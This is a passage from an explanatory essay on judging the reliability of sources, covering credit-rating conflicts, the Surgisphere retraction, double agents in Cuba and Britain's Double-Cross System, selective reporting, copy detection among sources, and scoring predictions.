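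It is harder to say how much of the failure the payments caused. Angelides (2010), who chaired a separate government inquiry, compared the agencies to a testing firm that finds that 90% of the toasters it rated as safe have caught fire. He asked whether the cause was bad models, payment by the bankers, the pursuit of market share or poor management. Weill (2010), who had led the team that monitored Moody's mortgage ratings, said in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* that in early 2007 the company believed the securities had enough protection against losses. If so, many of the ratings were honest mistakes. Even an honest certifier can be slow to look for reasons to change its mind when the people it certifies are paying it.

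An experiment in India gives better evidence that a certifier's incentives matter. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to get private auditors to measure their pollution, and normally chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared plants that kept this system with plants whose auditors the researchers assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent agencies rechecked some of the assigned auditors' readings, and in the second year these auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

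Under the old system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. The plants also polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment and how much from the rechecking. But it does show that the false reports were not just due to auditors being unable to measure pollution.

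A conflict of interest can persist even after people know about it. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the main American reform law passed after the crisis did little to stop companies paying for their own ratings.

### A check that nobody carried out

In May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients. The paper covered about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals and concluded that those who received the drug were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company run by one of the four authors. Within days the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug.

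Nobody outside Surgisphere had checked the data, though readers could easily assume that someone had. The company had not given the raw data even to the other three authors. Outside researchers soon noticed oddities. For instance, the paper counted more COVID-19 deaths in its Australian hospitals than all of Australia had recorded by that date. Surgisphere said it had mistakenly counted an Asian hospital as Australian.

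The other authors then arranged an independent review, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data, citing its agreements with hospitals. These authors retracted the paper on 4 June, less than two weeks after it appeared. On the same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study of COVID-19 patients that relied on Surgisphere's data.

Both journals had carried out peer review, but the reviewers did not make the check that many readers assumed they had. Carlisle's experience with the spreadsheets suggests that even a careful referee would have had trouble finding false data in a summary. The paper may have been right that the drug had no benefit, since randomised trials later found that the drug did not save patients in hospital. But no reader could have learned that from Surgisphere's figures, because nobody could confirm where they came from.

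### Spies who passed the test

Sometimes a deceiver sets out to be labelled reliable. An intelligence agency vets the people it recruits as spies, and those who pass become trusted sources. In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a major in Cuban intelligence stationed in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and defected to the United States. According to Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was a double agent working for Fidel Castro. The columnists' sources in the CIA said the agency had passed the agents' false information on to Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

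Little is publicly known about how the CIA vetted these people, though former officers have since said that some passed lie-detector tests. The agency evidently valued their work. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a press conference in Havana in July 1987 at which ten Cubans explained how they had deceived the agency. One of them, Eduardo Leal, said the CIA had given him a medal and a diploma at the suggestion of its director, William Casey.

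All ten said they had been working for Cuban intelligence before they made contact with the CIA. If this was typical, the agency was choosing from candidates its opponent had supplied, and even a fairly good test does badly in that situation. To use invented figures, suppose 90 of 100 candidates are doubles, and a test passes 80% of genuine recruits but only 40% of doubles. It will pass 8 genuine recruits and 36 doubles, so 82% of those who pass will be doubles. Aspillaga said others had begun as genuine agents and changed sides later. If so, the CIA's original judgment of them may have been right but out of date.

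The truth seems to have come out because of the defection rather than the CIA's checks. Cuban television began unmasking the double agents a month after Aspillaga left. As Time pointed out, Castro lost little by this, because Aspillaga was already talking to the CIA and the agents' cover was blown. To explain the unmasking, the agents first said the CIA had found them out, then that they wanted to expose its plots, and finally that their government had feared they were about to be discovered.

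Aspillaga was also a source, and could have been lying. A former American counter-intelligence official told the *Miami Herald* that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than an important intelligence officer, and might be misleading the United States. A false defector could do a lot of damage by persuading the CIA to distrust its real agents. But Cuba's broadcasts included film of American diplomats apparently collecting and leaving packages outside Havana, and the ten agents displayed radios that they said the CIA had given them. This is good evidence that Cuba controlled at least some of the network. The claim that *nearly all* the agents were doubles rests mainly on Aspillaga's word and on the names and dates he gave that the CIA could confirm.

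### True reports, carefully chosen

In all these cases the label was wrong, or at least out of date. But a source that deserves a label for accuracy can still mislead people by choosing which true things to report.

Suppose a company tests a new drug in 20 fair trials. Each trial has a 70% chance of favouring the drug if the drug works, and a 20% chance if it does not, because some patients get better anyway. (These numbers are invented.) The drug does not work, and four trials come out in its favour and 16 against. The company publishes the four accurately and in full, but does not publish the other 16.

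Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the drug works before reading the four reports. A favourable trial is 3.5 times as likely if the drug works (70%) as if it doesn't (20%). If the doctor takes the reports as ordinary trial results, the first raises the estimate from 10% to 28%, the second to 58%, the third to 83% and the fourth to 94%. The doctor becomes confident of something false, even though all four reports are true and the doctor applied the rule for odds correctly.

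An inspector who compared the reports with the hospital records would find every one true, so by the usual definition the company is 100% reliable. But the doctor needs to know how the company chose which reports to make.

| What the doctor knows | Chance that the drug works |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| Four favourable trials, apparently the only ones | 94% |
| Four favourable trials, from a company that keeps testing until it has four | 10% |
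| All 20 trials | about 3 in a million |

In the third row, the company would have kept running trials until it had four good results, so it would have ended up with four whether or not the drug worked. The likelihood ratio of four favourable reports is then 1, so the doctor should stay at 10%. To do better, the doctor has to find out how many trials there were.

Whether this counts as deception depends on intent. A company that hides 16 trials so that doctors will believe in the drug is paltering on a large scale. But a journal that prints the four because their results are more interesting can leave its readers with the same false belief without meaning to deceive anyone.

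### The tobacco strategy in a computer model

In the 1950s, as evidence grew that smoking causes cancer, American tobacco companies set up a research committee to cast doubt on it. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet highlighting research that suited the industry. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to test whether selecting results in this way could mislead people who respond sensibly to evidence.

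In the model, a group of scientists compares two treatments. Treatment A is known to work half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists do not know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates their confidence by Bayes' theorem. A group of policy makers does no research, starts out doubting B, and listens to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make B look worse than A.

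In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite, even though nobody had faked a result or done a bad study. The propagandist did best when the two treatments were nearly equal, when each study was small, and when policy makers listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often left policy makers more misled if they still listened to the same number, because a larger community produces more studies that happen to support the wrong conclusion.

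In another version, the propagandist runs fair studies of B and publishes only the unfavourable ones. This works best when the studies are as small as possible. Suppose the propagandist can afford 1,000 tests of B, which works 55% of the time. A single study of 1,000 tests has less than a one in a thousand chance of making B look worse than A. If the propagandist instead runs 100 studies of ten tests each, about 26 will make B look worse. With 1,000 studies of one test each, about 450 will be failures, and someone who sees only those will think B has never worked.

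Weatherall and colleagues found that passing on other people's results was often a more effective way to mislead policy makers than producing new ones, as well as cheaper and less risky. Even a well-meaning journalist who reported one result on each side in every round, for balance, could do some harm. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if they had seen all the results or a random pair.

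The model shows that the strategy *can* work, but by itself it cannot show that the strategy delayed action on smoking. Its simulated policy makers are also rather trusting, since they treat the propagandist's results like any others even though those results all point the same way. In the main version, they also count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting reduced the propagandist's influence, but the overall pattern remained.

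A suspicious reader might do better than these policy makers. Weatherall and colleagues suggest listening to as many scientists as possible and checking whether one source's results are unusually one-sided compared with everyone else's. They also warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

Checking credentials does little to guard against this kind of selection, because a propagandist may use the work of excellent researchers. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a respected scientist who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. Because his finding was correct, it was useful to companies that wanted people to think about causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

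### Why people should still use labels

These failures are memorable partly because they are unusual. Most licensed pilots can fly, and most qualified doctors have been to medical school. An imperfect label is still useful if honest and competent sources are more likely than others to have it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 financial advisers are dishonest, and that 80% of the honest ones hold a certificate but only 30% of the dishonest ones do. Of the 750 advisers with a certificate, 30 are dishonest, or 4%. Of the 250 without one, 70 are dishonest, or 28%. A client who insists on the certificate cuts the risk of choosing a dishonest adviser from 10% to 4%. In the earlier example, where 10% of statements were lies, a listener who judged them by the speaker's words and manner reduced the share of lies among the statements they believed only to 8.8%. People who ignore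 labels because labels sometimes fail may rely on something worse instead.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, and that experts have much the same biases. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that mental health professionals have many credentials but doubtful expertise. This is a good reason to ask whether a label in a particular field goes with better results, but not to hire an unlicensed mechanic to repair brakes, since anyone can see whether that work succeeds.

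A label can also become less reliable as people come to depend on it. If clients refuse to hire advisers without the certificate, dishonest advisers have more reason to get one. Once 80% of the dishonest advisers have it, they make up 80 of the 800 certified advisers, or 10%, the same share as among all advisers. The certificate looks the same as before, so a client who wants to know how far to trust it has to find out how many dishonest advisers now hold one.

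## What agreement between sources shows

Someone who doubts an adviser's certificate or a newspaper's report can consult a second adviser or newspaper. If the two sources agree, most people feel surer of the claim, but whether they should depends on how the sources came to agree.

Suppose three newspapers each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and a reader has no idea whether the council has approved a new bridge. One newspaper reports that it has. This report is four times as likely if the council approved the bridge as if it didn't, so the odds that it did become 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second newspaper sent its own reporter and says the same, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. A third independent report makes them 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

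If the second and third newspapers instead copied the first, they would have printed the story whether or not it was true, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The reader should stay at 80%, even if a hundred more newspapers copied it.

Many sources are only partly independent. If the second newspaper copies half of its stories and investigates the rest, it will repeat this one 90% of the time if the story is true and 60% of the time if the story is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which raises the reader's confidence in the story from 80% to 86%.

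Sometimes the lack of a second report is informative. Liberatore (2016), in *Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment*, describes a hoax Wikipedia article about Porchesia, an invented Mediterranean island with 300,000 inhabitants. Wikipedia's articles on the Mediterranean and on Europe never mentioned it, although they should have mentioned a real island of that size. The hoax still lasted ten months.

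### Grading sources without an answer key

Under certain conditions, three independent sources are enough to find out how accurate they are without knowing any of the right answers.

Suppose the sources answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. "Yes" and "no" are right equally often, and each source is as accurate on one as on the other. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

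agreement rate = (accuracy of first × accuracy of second) + (error rate of first × error rate of second)

For each source, let *a* = 2 × accuracy − 1. This is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that tosses a coin, and −1 for one that is always wrong. The equation then simplifies to

2 × agreement rate − 1 = *a* of first × *a* of second

This is a special case of a result that Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) proved in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. If the three accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the values of *a* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

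| Pair | Agreement rate | Doubled, minus one |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 | 0.24 |

Someone who has only the three lists of answers can count how often each pair agrees and use those counts to work out the last column. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 gives the square of the first source's *a* times the *a* of each of the other two. Dividing by 0.24, the product of the other two, leaves 0.64, the square of the first source's *a*. So its *a* is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two sources.

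Two sources would not be enough to work out how accurate each one is. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits a perfect source and one with an accuracy of 0.74.

The list of questions also has to be long. With 100 questions, chance typically moves an agreement rate by four or five percentage points. If the three rates came out as 0.78, 0.66 and 0.60, the first source's accuracy would seem to be 0.97. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 sources, some of them worse than chance, answering 600 questions. Their method ranked the best source first at least 80% of the time and among the top five more than 99% of the time.

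A more serious difficulty is that 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. If *a* is −0.8 for the first source, −0.6 for the second and −0.4 for the third, their accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and they agree with each other just as often as before. Three sources that are mostly wrong therefore look the same as three that are mostly right. Parisi and colleagues choose between the two solutions by assuming that most sources do better than chance. This is usually sensible, but someone who fears that a whole group of sources is lying about a subject cannot assume it.

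The other conditions matter too. Two sources that answer "no" to every question always agree, so the simple formula would give them a perfect score even though they know nothing. The general version of the result avoids this by using covariance, which measures how far two sources' answers vary together and is zero if either source always gives the same answer. Turning covariances into accuracies requires knowing how common each answer is, and *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows how to estimate that too.

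*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises an earlier attempt to apply agreement rates to three independent sources, and instead counts every pattern of answers. Three sources can answer a yes-or-no question in eight ways. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so any seven determine the eighth. Seven frequencies are just enough to find seven unknowns: each source's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes", its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no", and how often the correct answer is "yes".

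### Two copies and an honest source

All of this assumes that the sources err independently. Suppose the first source is honest and has an accuracy of 0.9, the second has an accuracy of 0.7, and the third simply copies the second. The first source agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and the second and third always agree. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting one gives 0.32, 0.32 and 1.

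For the honest source, 0.32 × 0.32 ÷ 1 is the square of 0.32, so its accuracy comes out as 0.66. For each of the copies, 0.32 × 1 ÷ 0.32 is 1, so their accuracy comes out as perfect. This amounts to scoring the honest source against the copies' answers as if those were correct. A majority vote would go wrong in the same way, because the two copies would win every time.

Testing whether the sources are independent takes a fourth source, because three agreement rates are only enough to work out the three unknowns. Suppose the fourth is independent of the others and has an accuracy of 0.8. Four sources can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if all four were independent, multiplying the two pairs' figures would give the same result for each split. Here two of the splits give 0.077, but the split that pairs the copies with each other gives 0.48, so some of the sources must share their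 errors.

The test doesn't show which ones. The second and third sources may be copies, or they may both be perfect while the first and fourth, with accuracies of 0.66 and 0.62, keep making the same mistakes. Both explanations fit every answer on the list equally well. Choosing between them requires other information, such as who could have copied from whom.

### Truth discovery

Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least 1979, when A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed estimating the right answers and the sources' error rates together. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, often the majority view, and scores each source against it. It then counts the votes again, giving more weight to the sources that scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Parisi and colleagues point out that a poor first guess can lead to a poor final answer.

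Medical researchers face the same problem when they have several tests for a disease but no perfect test to compare them with. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes one solution that uses results from several populations. The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in every population, and that the tests err independently both among people who have the disease and among those who don't.

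Computer scientists use such methods to resolve conflicts between websites or databases, and call this truth discovery. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, give its general principle, which is to trust sources that are often right and to believe what trusted sources say. Their example uses three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of the sources list Barack Obama's as Kenya, so a majority vote gets it wrong. According to the survey, truth discovery would choose the third source's answer, Hawaii.

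But the answers in this example don't justify that choice. The second and third sources agree about Lincoln, Kennedy and Franklin Roosevelt. The first source agrees with the second about George Washington and with the third about Obama, and all three disagree about Gandhi. The pattern of agreement therefore supports the second and third sources equally. Someone who trusted the third would reach an equally consistent set of answers, in which Obama was born in Kenya and Washington in Maryland. Readers prefer the second source because they already know where Obama was born.

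Li and colleagues acknowledge that these methods have limits. Many assume that sources do not copy from each other. Most also start by treating every source as equally reliable, so they may work only if most sources are reliable. In one difficult task that the survey mentions, 18 systems gave responses, and 62% of the correct responses came from only one or two systems each. Knowing even a few of the right answers improved results.

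### Mistakes in common

The best-known way to detect copying is to look for shared mistakes. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) imagine five sources that list where five researchers work. Only the first is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copy from the third, which is right about only two, so a majority vote gives the wrong workplace for three researchers.

The first and second sources also agree about three of the researchers, but they are right about all three. This isn't suspicious, because two well-informed people will often give the same right answer and are much less likely to give the same wrong one.

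Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, each question has 50 equally likely wrong answers, and a source that copies takes 80% of its answers from the other. By Dong and colleagues' formulas, the two will give the same *right* answer 64% of the time if they are independent and 77% of the time if one is copying, so this agreement is only 1.2 times as likely with copying. They will give the same *wrong* answer 0.08% of the time if they are independent and 16% of the time if one is copying, so this agreement is 200 times as likely with copying.

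A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when mistakes are common. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources are each right about only a fifth of American state capitals, and sharing one wrong capital makes copying about 49 times as likely. A shared mistake is also weaker evidence when there are few ways to be wrong. If the questions in the earlier example had been yes-or-no, with only one wrong answer each, the ratio would have been about 4 instead of 200.

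Finding out which source copied the other takes more work. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests comparing a source's accuracy on the items it shares with another source to its accuracy on the rest. A pupil who gets 95% on the answers that match a neighbour's and 40% on the others probably copied from the neighbour.

To detect copying from shared mistakes, one has to know which answers are mistakes, and that is what comparing the sources is meant to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the correct answers, each source's accuracy and the copying together, in repeated rounds. They warn that the calculation must include copying from the first round, because otherwise a much-copied source may win the early votes, and its mistakes will then count as correct answers that the copiers happen to share.

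They tested this on author lists from 877 online bookshops, covering 1,263 computer science books. For 100 randomly chosen books, they compared the results with the names on the covers. A simple vote among the shops got 71% of the author lists right. Weighting the shops by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops got 58% right, so being copied often was a poor sign of accuracy.

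The bookshops were presumably copying to save work, and had little reason to hide it. Copying is harder to detect when the copied source is accurate, as Li and colleagues note, because the copies then share few mistakes. A careful deceiver can exploit this by having several accomplices tell the truth about everything except one important matter. They will share only one mistake, and a reader who could recognise it as a mistake would not need to study the pattern of shared mistakes.

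### When one person may control them all

Parisi and colleagues also studied what they call a cartel, a group of sources that all aim for the same set of false answers. If those answers are unrelated to the truth and there are enough questions, their method ignores the cartel as long as the honest sources have more total weight. An honest source's weight is the square of its *a*, while a cartel member's weight depends on how closely it follows the cartel's answers. An honest source with an accuracy of 0.8 has a weight of 0.36, and a cartel member that always gives the cartel's answers has a weight of 1, so ten such members would outweigh 27 such honest sources. In the simulations, the method worked well when the cartel made up 20% of the sources, but every method failed once the cartel became too large.

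Even a small chance of common control greatly reduces what agreement is worth. Suppose a general thinks that the enemy is as likely as not to attack at Calais, and asks agents who are each right 80% of the time if they are honest. There is a 5% chance that the enemy controls all of them and makes them all give the wrong answer. (These figures are invented.)

| Agents who all say "Calais" | Chance of Calais if the agents are certainly independent | Chance of Calais with a 5% risk of enemy control |
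|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 89% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 18% |

In the last column, the chance rises and then falls. Ten honest agents with an accuracy of 80% would all be right only 11% of the time, and twenty would all be right about 1% of the time. Controlled agents, however, agree whenever their controller wants them to. So after some point, each further agent who says "Calais" makes it less likely that the attack will come there. This happens only when honest sources would often be wrong. If each were right 99% of the time, unanimity among twenty would be normal, and the general could be 94% sure.

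A controller who understands this will let some of the agents disagree.

### The Double-Cross System

Cuba later ran much of the CIA's network on the island, but historians know far more about how Britain did the same to Germany in the Second World War. Masterman (1972), an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised the double agents' reports. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, which he wrote as an internal report in 1945, he says that through double agents "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". He limits the claim to the years between the fall of France in 1940 and the Allied return in 1944, when it was hard to enter Britain unnoticed. MI5, the British security service, says it turned 120 German agents during the war.

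Some of the agents were captured spies who agreed to cooperate to save their lives, and others had wanted to work for Britain from the start. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, or "double cross", decided what they could tell the Germans. Much of what the agents said had to be true, because a lie would be believed only after a long run of accurate reports. The committee compared the agents' messages and removed obvious contradictions, but Masterman says it also took care not to make the reports too similar.

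As a precaution, the Germans would give a new spy the name of an existing agent to contact in an emergency, and that agent was almost always one MI5 already controlled. MI5 even ran one agent, a Belgian seaman codenamed Scruffy, in an obviously bogus way. It hoped the Germans would notice, conclude that the British were bad at running double agents, and trust the other agents more, but the Germans never noticed. Masterman thinks one reason for such mistakes was that a German intelligence officer's prestige, and presumably his income, depended on the agents he had recruited, so he would defend them against anyone who doubted them.

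The most successful agent was a Spaniard, Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he hated Nazism and got himself recruited by the Germans as a spy in England. He then went to Lisbon and made up his reports from a guidebook and some magazines. He had never been to Britain, and the Germans did not spot the mistake when he told them that men in Glasgow would "do anything for a litre of wine". After he reached London in 1942, he and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, built up a network of 27 imaginary sub-agents, whom the Germans took for real informants all over Britain. (Masterman's figures for early 1944 are slightly different.)

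In 1944 the Allies used the agents to try to make the Germans expect the main invasion of France near Calais, and to go on expecting it after the landings in Normandy on 6 June. The agents reported a large army group in south-east England, many of whose divisions did not exist. On 9 June Garbo told the Germans that none of this army group had taken part in the landings, and that Normandy was a diversion. Two days later, Berlin described his network's reports of the past week as "confirmed without exception".

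The Germans had checked some of what the agents told them. The agents had described real divisions that later reached France, where the Germans could confirm the reports from prisoners. The imaginary divisions supposedly stayed in England, and the Germans had almost no evidence for them except the agents' reports. Each true report the Germans confirmed made them readier to believe the false ones.

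Masterman says that about seven divisions the Germans might have sent to Normandy stayed near Calais for two weeks after the landings. MI5 says that 21 divisions remained there throughout July and August. The Allies also used dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, and Hitler had already thought Calais the most likely target, so the agents were only part of the reason. Masterman thought it pointless to guess how much each part of the deception contributed. But the Germans were clearly pleased with Garbo, and at the end of July they told him he had won the Iron Cross.

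The British were also unsure what to believe. For much of the war they feared that Germany had other, unknown agents in Britain whose reports would expose the false ones. In early 1941 Masterman began to see only "dimly, very dimly", as HistoryNet quotes him, that MI5 might control the entire network. He later thought the British had been too cautious and had missed chances to deceive the Germans more boldly.

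The British also worried that a man codenamed Ostro might name the right invasion beaches by luck. He worked from Spain and Portugal and sold the Germans reports from agents in England. Masterman says that these agents were imaginary too, but Ostro made them up for himself, and the British had no control over him.

The double agents could not have told the British whether the deception was working, since they knew only what their German employers chose to tell them. The British found out by intercepting and decrypting German radio messages, which showed that the agents' reports had reached Berlin and been believed. The Germans did not know that anyone was reading these messages, so they had no reason to plant false information in them.

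## Checking a source against something it does not control

The decrypted messages could have shown the British that their deception was failing, and the Germans were not writing them for the British to read. Likewise, any useful check on a source must be able to count against the source, and the source must be unable to arrange the result.

Roxanne's bootstrapping fails the first condition, because her log could never show an error in the gauge. The saver who called the auditor at the number printed on the fund's statement met the first condition, because she might have heard that the figures were wrong. She did not meet the second, because the fund had chosen who would answer.

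Suppose there is a 5% chance that a source is deceptive, and that honest sources pass a certain check 95% of the time. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other examples below.) If deceivers pass it 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of deception to 1.6%. If deceivers can arrange the result and always pass, a pass raises the chance slightly, to 5.2%.

A deceiver can arrange to pass a check without controlling it. The British did not control the prisoners who confirmed the double agents' true reports, but they decided which reports would be true. A source that can predict which of its reports people will check can pass every check by making those reports true, and lie in the others.

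What one checks a source against can sometimes be wrong, as long as the source has no influence over when it is wrong. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) raise the concern that comparing a source with outcomes assumes the outcomes are certain. Even someone evaluating a pregnancy test sees only a growing belly and later a baby, and has to infer the pregnancy. They answer that, in practice, a test of unknown reliability is obviously different from an outcome that people can know by ordinary standards.

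### News about one's own subject

The easiest check is to read what a source reports about something one knows at first hand. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described in a speech how people do this and then ignore the result. A reader finds a newspaper article on a subject he knows well, which for Crichton was show business, full of mistakes. Some articles reverse cause and effect, which Crichton called "wet streets cause rain" stories. The reader then turns to the foreign news and believes it as if he had never read the first article. Crichton named this Gell-Mann amnesia after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it, and admitted that he used the famous name to make himself and the effect seem more important.

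Crichton gave no data on how common the amnesia is. He also didn't consider whether a newspaper's mistakes about physics are good evidence about the accuracy of its foreign news, which different journalists may write. Suppose a physicist thinks that each section of a newspaper is equally likely to be careful, with serious mistakes in 5% of its articles, or careless, with serious mistakes in 40%. She reads ten physics articles and finds serious mistakes in three. That result is about 20 times as likely from a careless section as from a careful one, so she can be 95% sure that the physics coverage is careless.

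If she thinks there is a 60% chance that all the sections share the same standards and a 40% chance that their standards are unrelated, the chance that the foreign news is careless rises from 50% to 77%. Leaving it at 50% would be Gell-Mann amnesia, but raising it to 95% would be going too far.

She also has to count the good articles, since the bad ones are much easier to remember. She should ignore simplifications that annoy a physicist but would not mislead other readers.

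This check works best on sources with a large audience. A national newspaper has readers who know about physics, farming and tax law, and its editors cannot know which of them will read a particular article closely. An adviser with one client can find out what the client knows and take care to be accurate only on those subjects.

### Judging a source by one's own opinions

Readers can easily confuse what they know first-hand with what they believe. A reader who distrusts a newspaper because it misreported a meeting she attended has checked it, but if she distrusts it because it disagrees with her about the economy, she may only have compared it with an opinion she got from another newspaper.

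In experiments described in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated sources as more reliable when the sources made claims the participants expected. This seems reasonable, since you would be right to think less of a stranger who told you that the Earth is flat.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used computer simulations to test whether this strategy makes people's beliefs more accurate. They used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a person hears a source make repeated statements about a single claim and revises two estimates after each one. The first is the probability that the claim is true:

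new odds of the claim = old odds × trust ÷ (1 − trust)

(This applies when the source says the claim is true. A statement that it is false divides the odds by the same amount.) Trust here is the person's average estimate of how often the source is right. It rises if the statement agrees with what the person already thought likely, and falls if it doesn't.

Suppose Ben has no opinion about a claim and starts with a trust of two thirds in a source, as the simulated people did. The source tells him five times that the claim is true. Olsson's formulas give these results.

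| Statements heard | Ben's belief in the claim | Ben's trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 79% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% |

The table is the same whether the source is completely honest or lying every time. Ben got his opinion from the source, so the source agrees with him, and he trusts it more. If he had kept his trust fixed at two thirds, he would have ended up 97% sure instead of 99%.

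In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) describe the simulations and repeat them with a second model. Each simulated person received ten statements, each true with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. People who revised their trust were hardly more accurate than those who never did, and with good sources they were slightly less accurate. When the source consistently lied, nobody found out, even though Olsson's model allows a person to conclude that a source is a liar. In that model, people who began by trusting the liar even a little never did.

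In the simulations, knowing beforehand what share of such claims are true often improved people's estimates of the source, but it did much less for the accuracy of their beliefs. Suppose Ben knows that only 5% of claims like this one are true. The source's first statement in favour of the claim raises his belief only to about 10% and lowers his trust in the source to 52%. After a second statement, his trust falls to 43%, and from then on he counts the source's word as evidence against the claim. He will usually be right to do so, but if this claim is one of the true 5%, he has dismissed an honest source.

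The strategy can also divide a group. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) simulated groups of 30 to 90 people who received evidence about one claim. A group counted as polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure the claim was true and another was equally sure it was false. Among people who did not talk to each other, this happened only if they revised their trust to fit their beliefs. Talking made polarisation more common, even among people whose trust was fixed.

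These simulated people are simpler than real ones. They consider only one claim and treat each statement as independent of the earlier ones, which can exaggerate the effect of early luck. Disagreement with your beliefs can still be evidence against a source. You can distrust a stranger who says the Earth is flat, for example, because your reasons for thinking it round don't come from him. It helps to ask where a belief came from before using it to test a source.

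### Predictions with a date

Most people have little first-hand knowledge of the subjects they need advice about, but they can check whether a source's predictions come true. To do this, they can write down exactly what the source predicts, the deadline, the probability it gives, and who will determine whether the event happened. A prediction of "trouble in the markets" is no use, because there is some in almost any year.

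A common way to score predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A source that says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If its 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, its average score is 0.16. A source that is right just as often but always claims to be certain averages 0.20, so exaggerating its confidence worsens its score. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

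The score also depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get an excellent score by predicting that the sun will rise, so the fairest comparison is between sources that answered the same questions. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) modelled how novices might learn from such comparisons. Their simulated people start without knowing who is an expert and gradually give more weight to those who perform better than they do.

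A source usually can't control the future, but it may control which predictions people see. Suppose a tipster writes to 6,400 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 3,200 who received the correct prediction, and splits them the same way. If he continues like this, after six weeks 100 people have received six correct predictions in a row. Each of them may calculate, correctly, that a guesser would manage this only once in 64 tries. The defence is to insist on a public list of all the tipster's predictions, made before the results are known.

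Some sources both make predictions and report whether they came true. A fraudulent fund can predict a 10% profit and later announce that it made one. The client has no independent evidence of the profit until the money arrives in an account that the fund doesn't control.

Many questions never get a definitive answer. Hahn and colleagues give the example of whether Lee Harvey Oswald murdered President Kennedy, an event that can't be repeated to test the witnesses' accounts. Forecasts of large social changes can eventually be checked, but often too late to help. According to Geer's (2015) summary, Crichton argued in his speech, which was mostly about prediction, that nobody knows the future and that sweeping predictions have a poor record. If so, a source that makes such predictions badly may still be reliable about recent events.

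### Sixty clean checks

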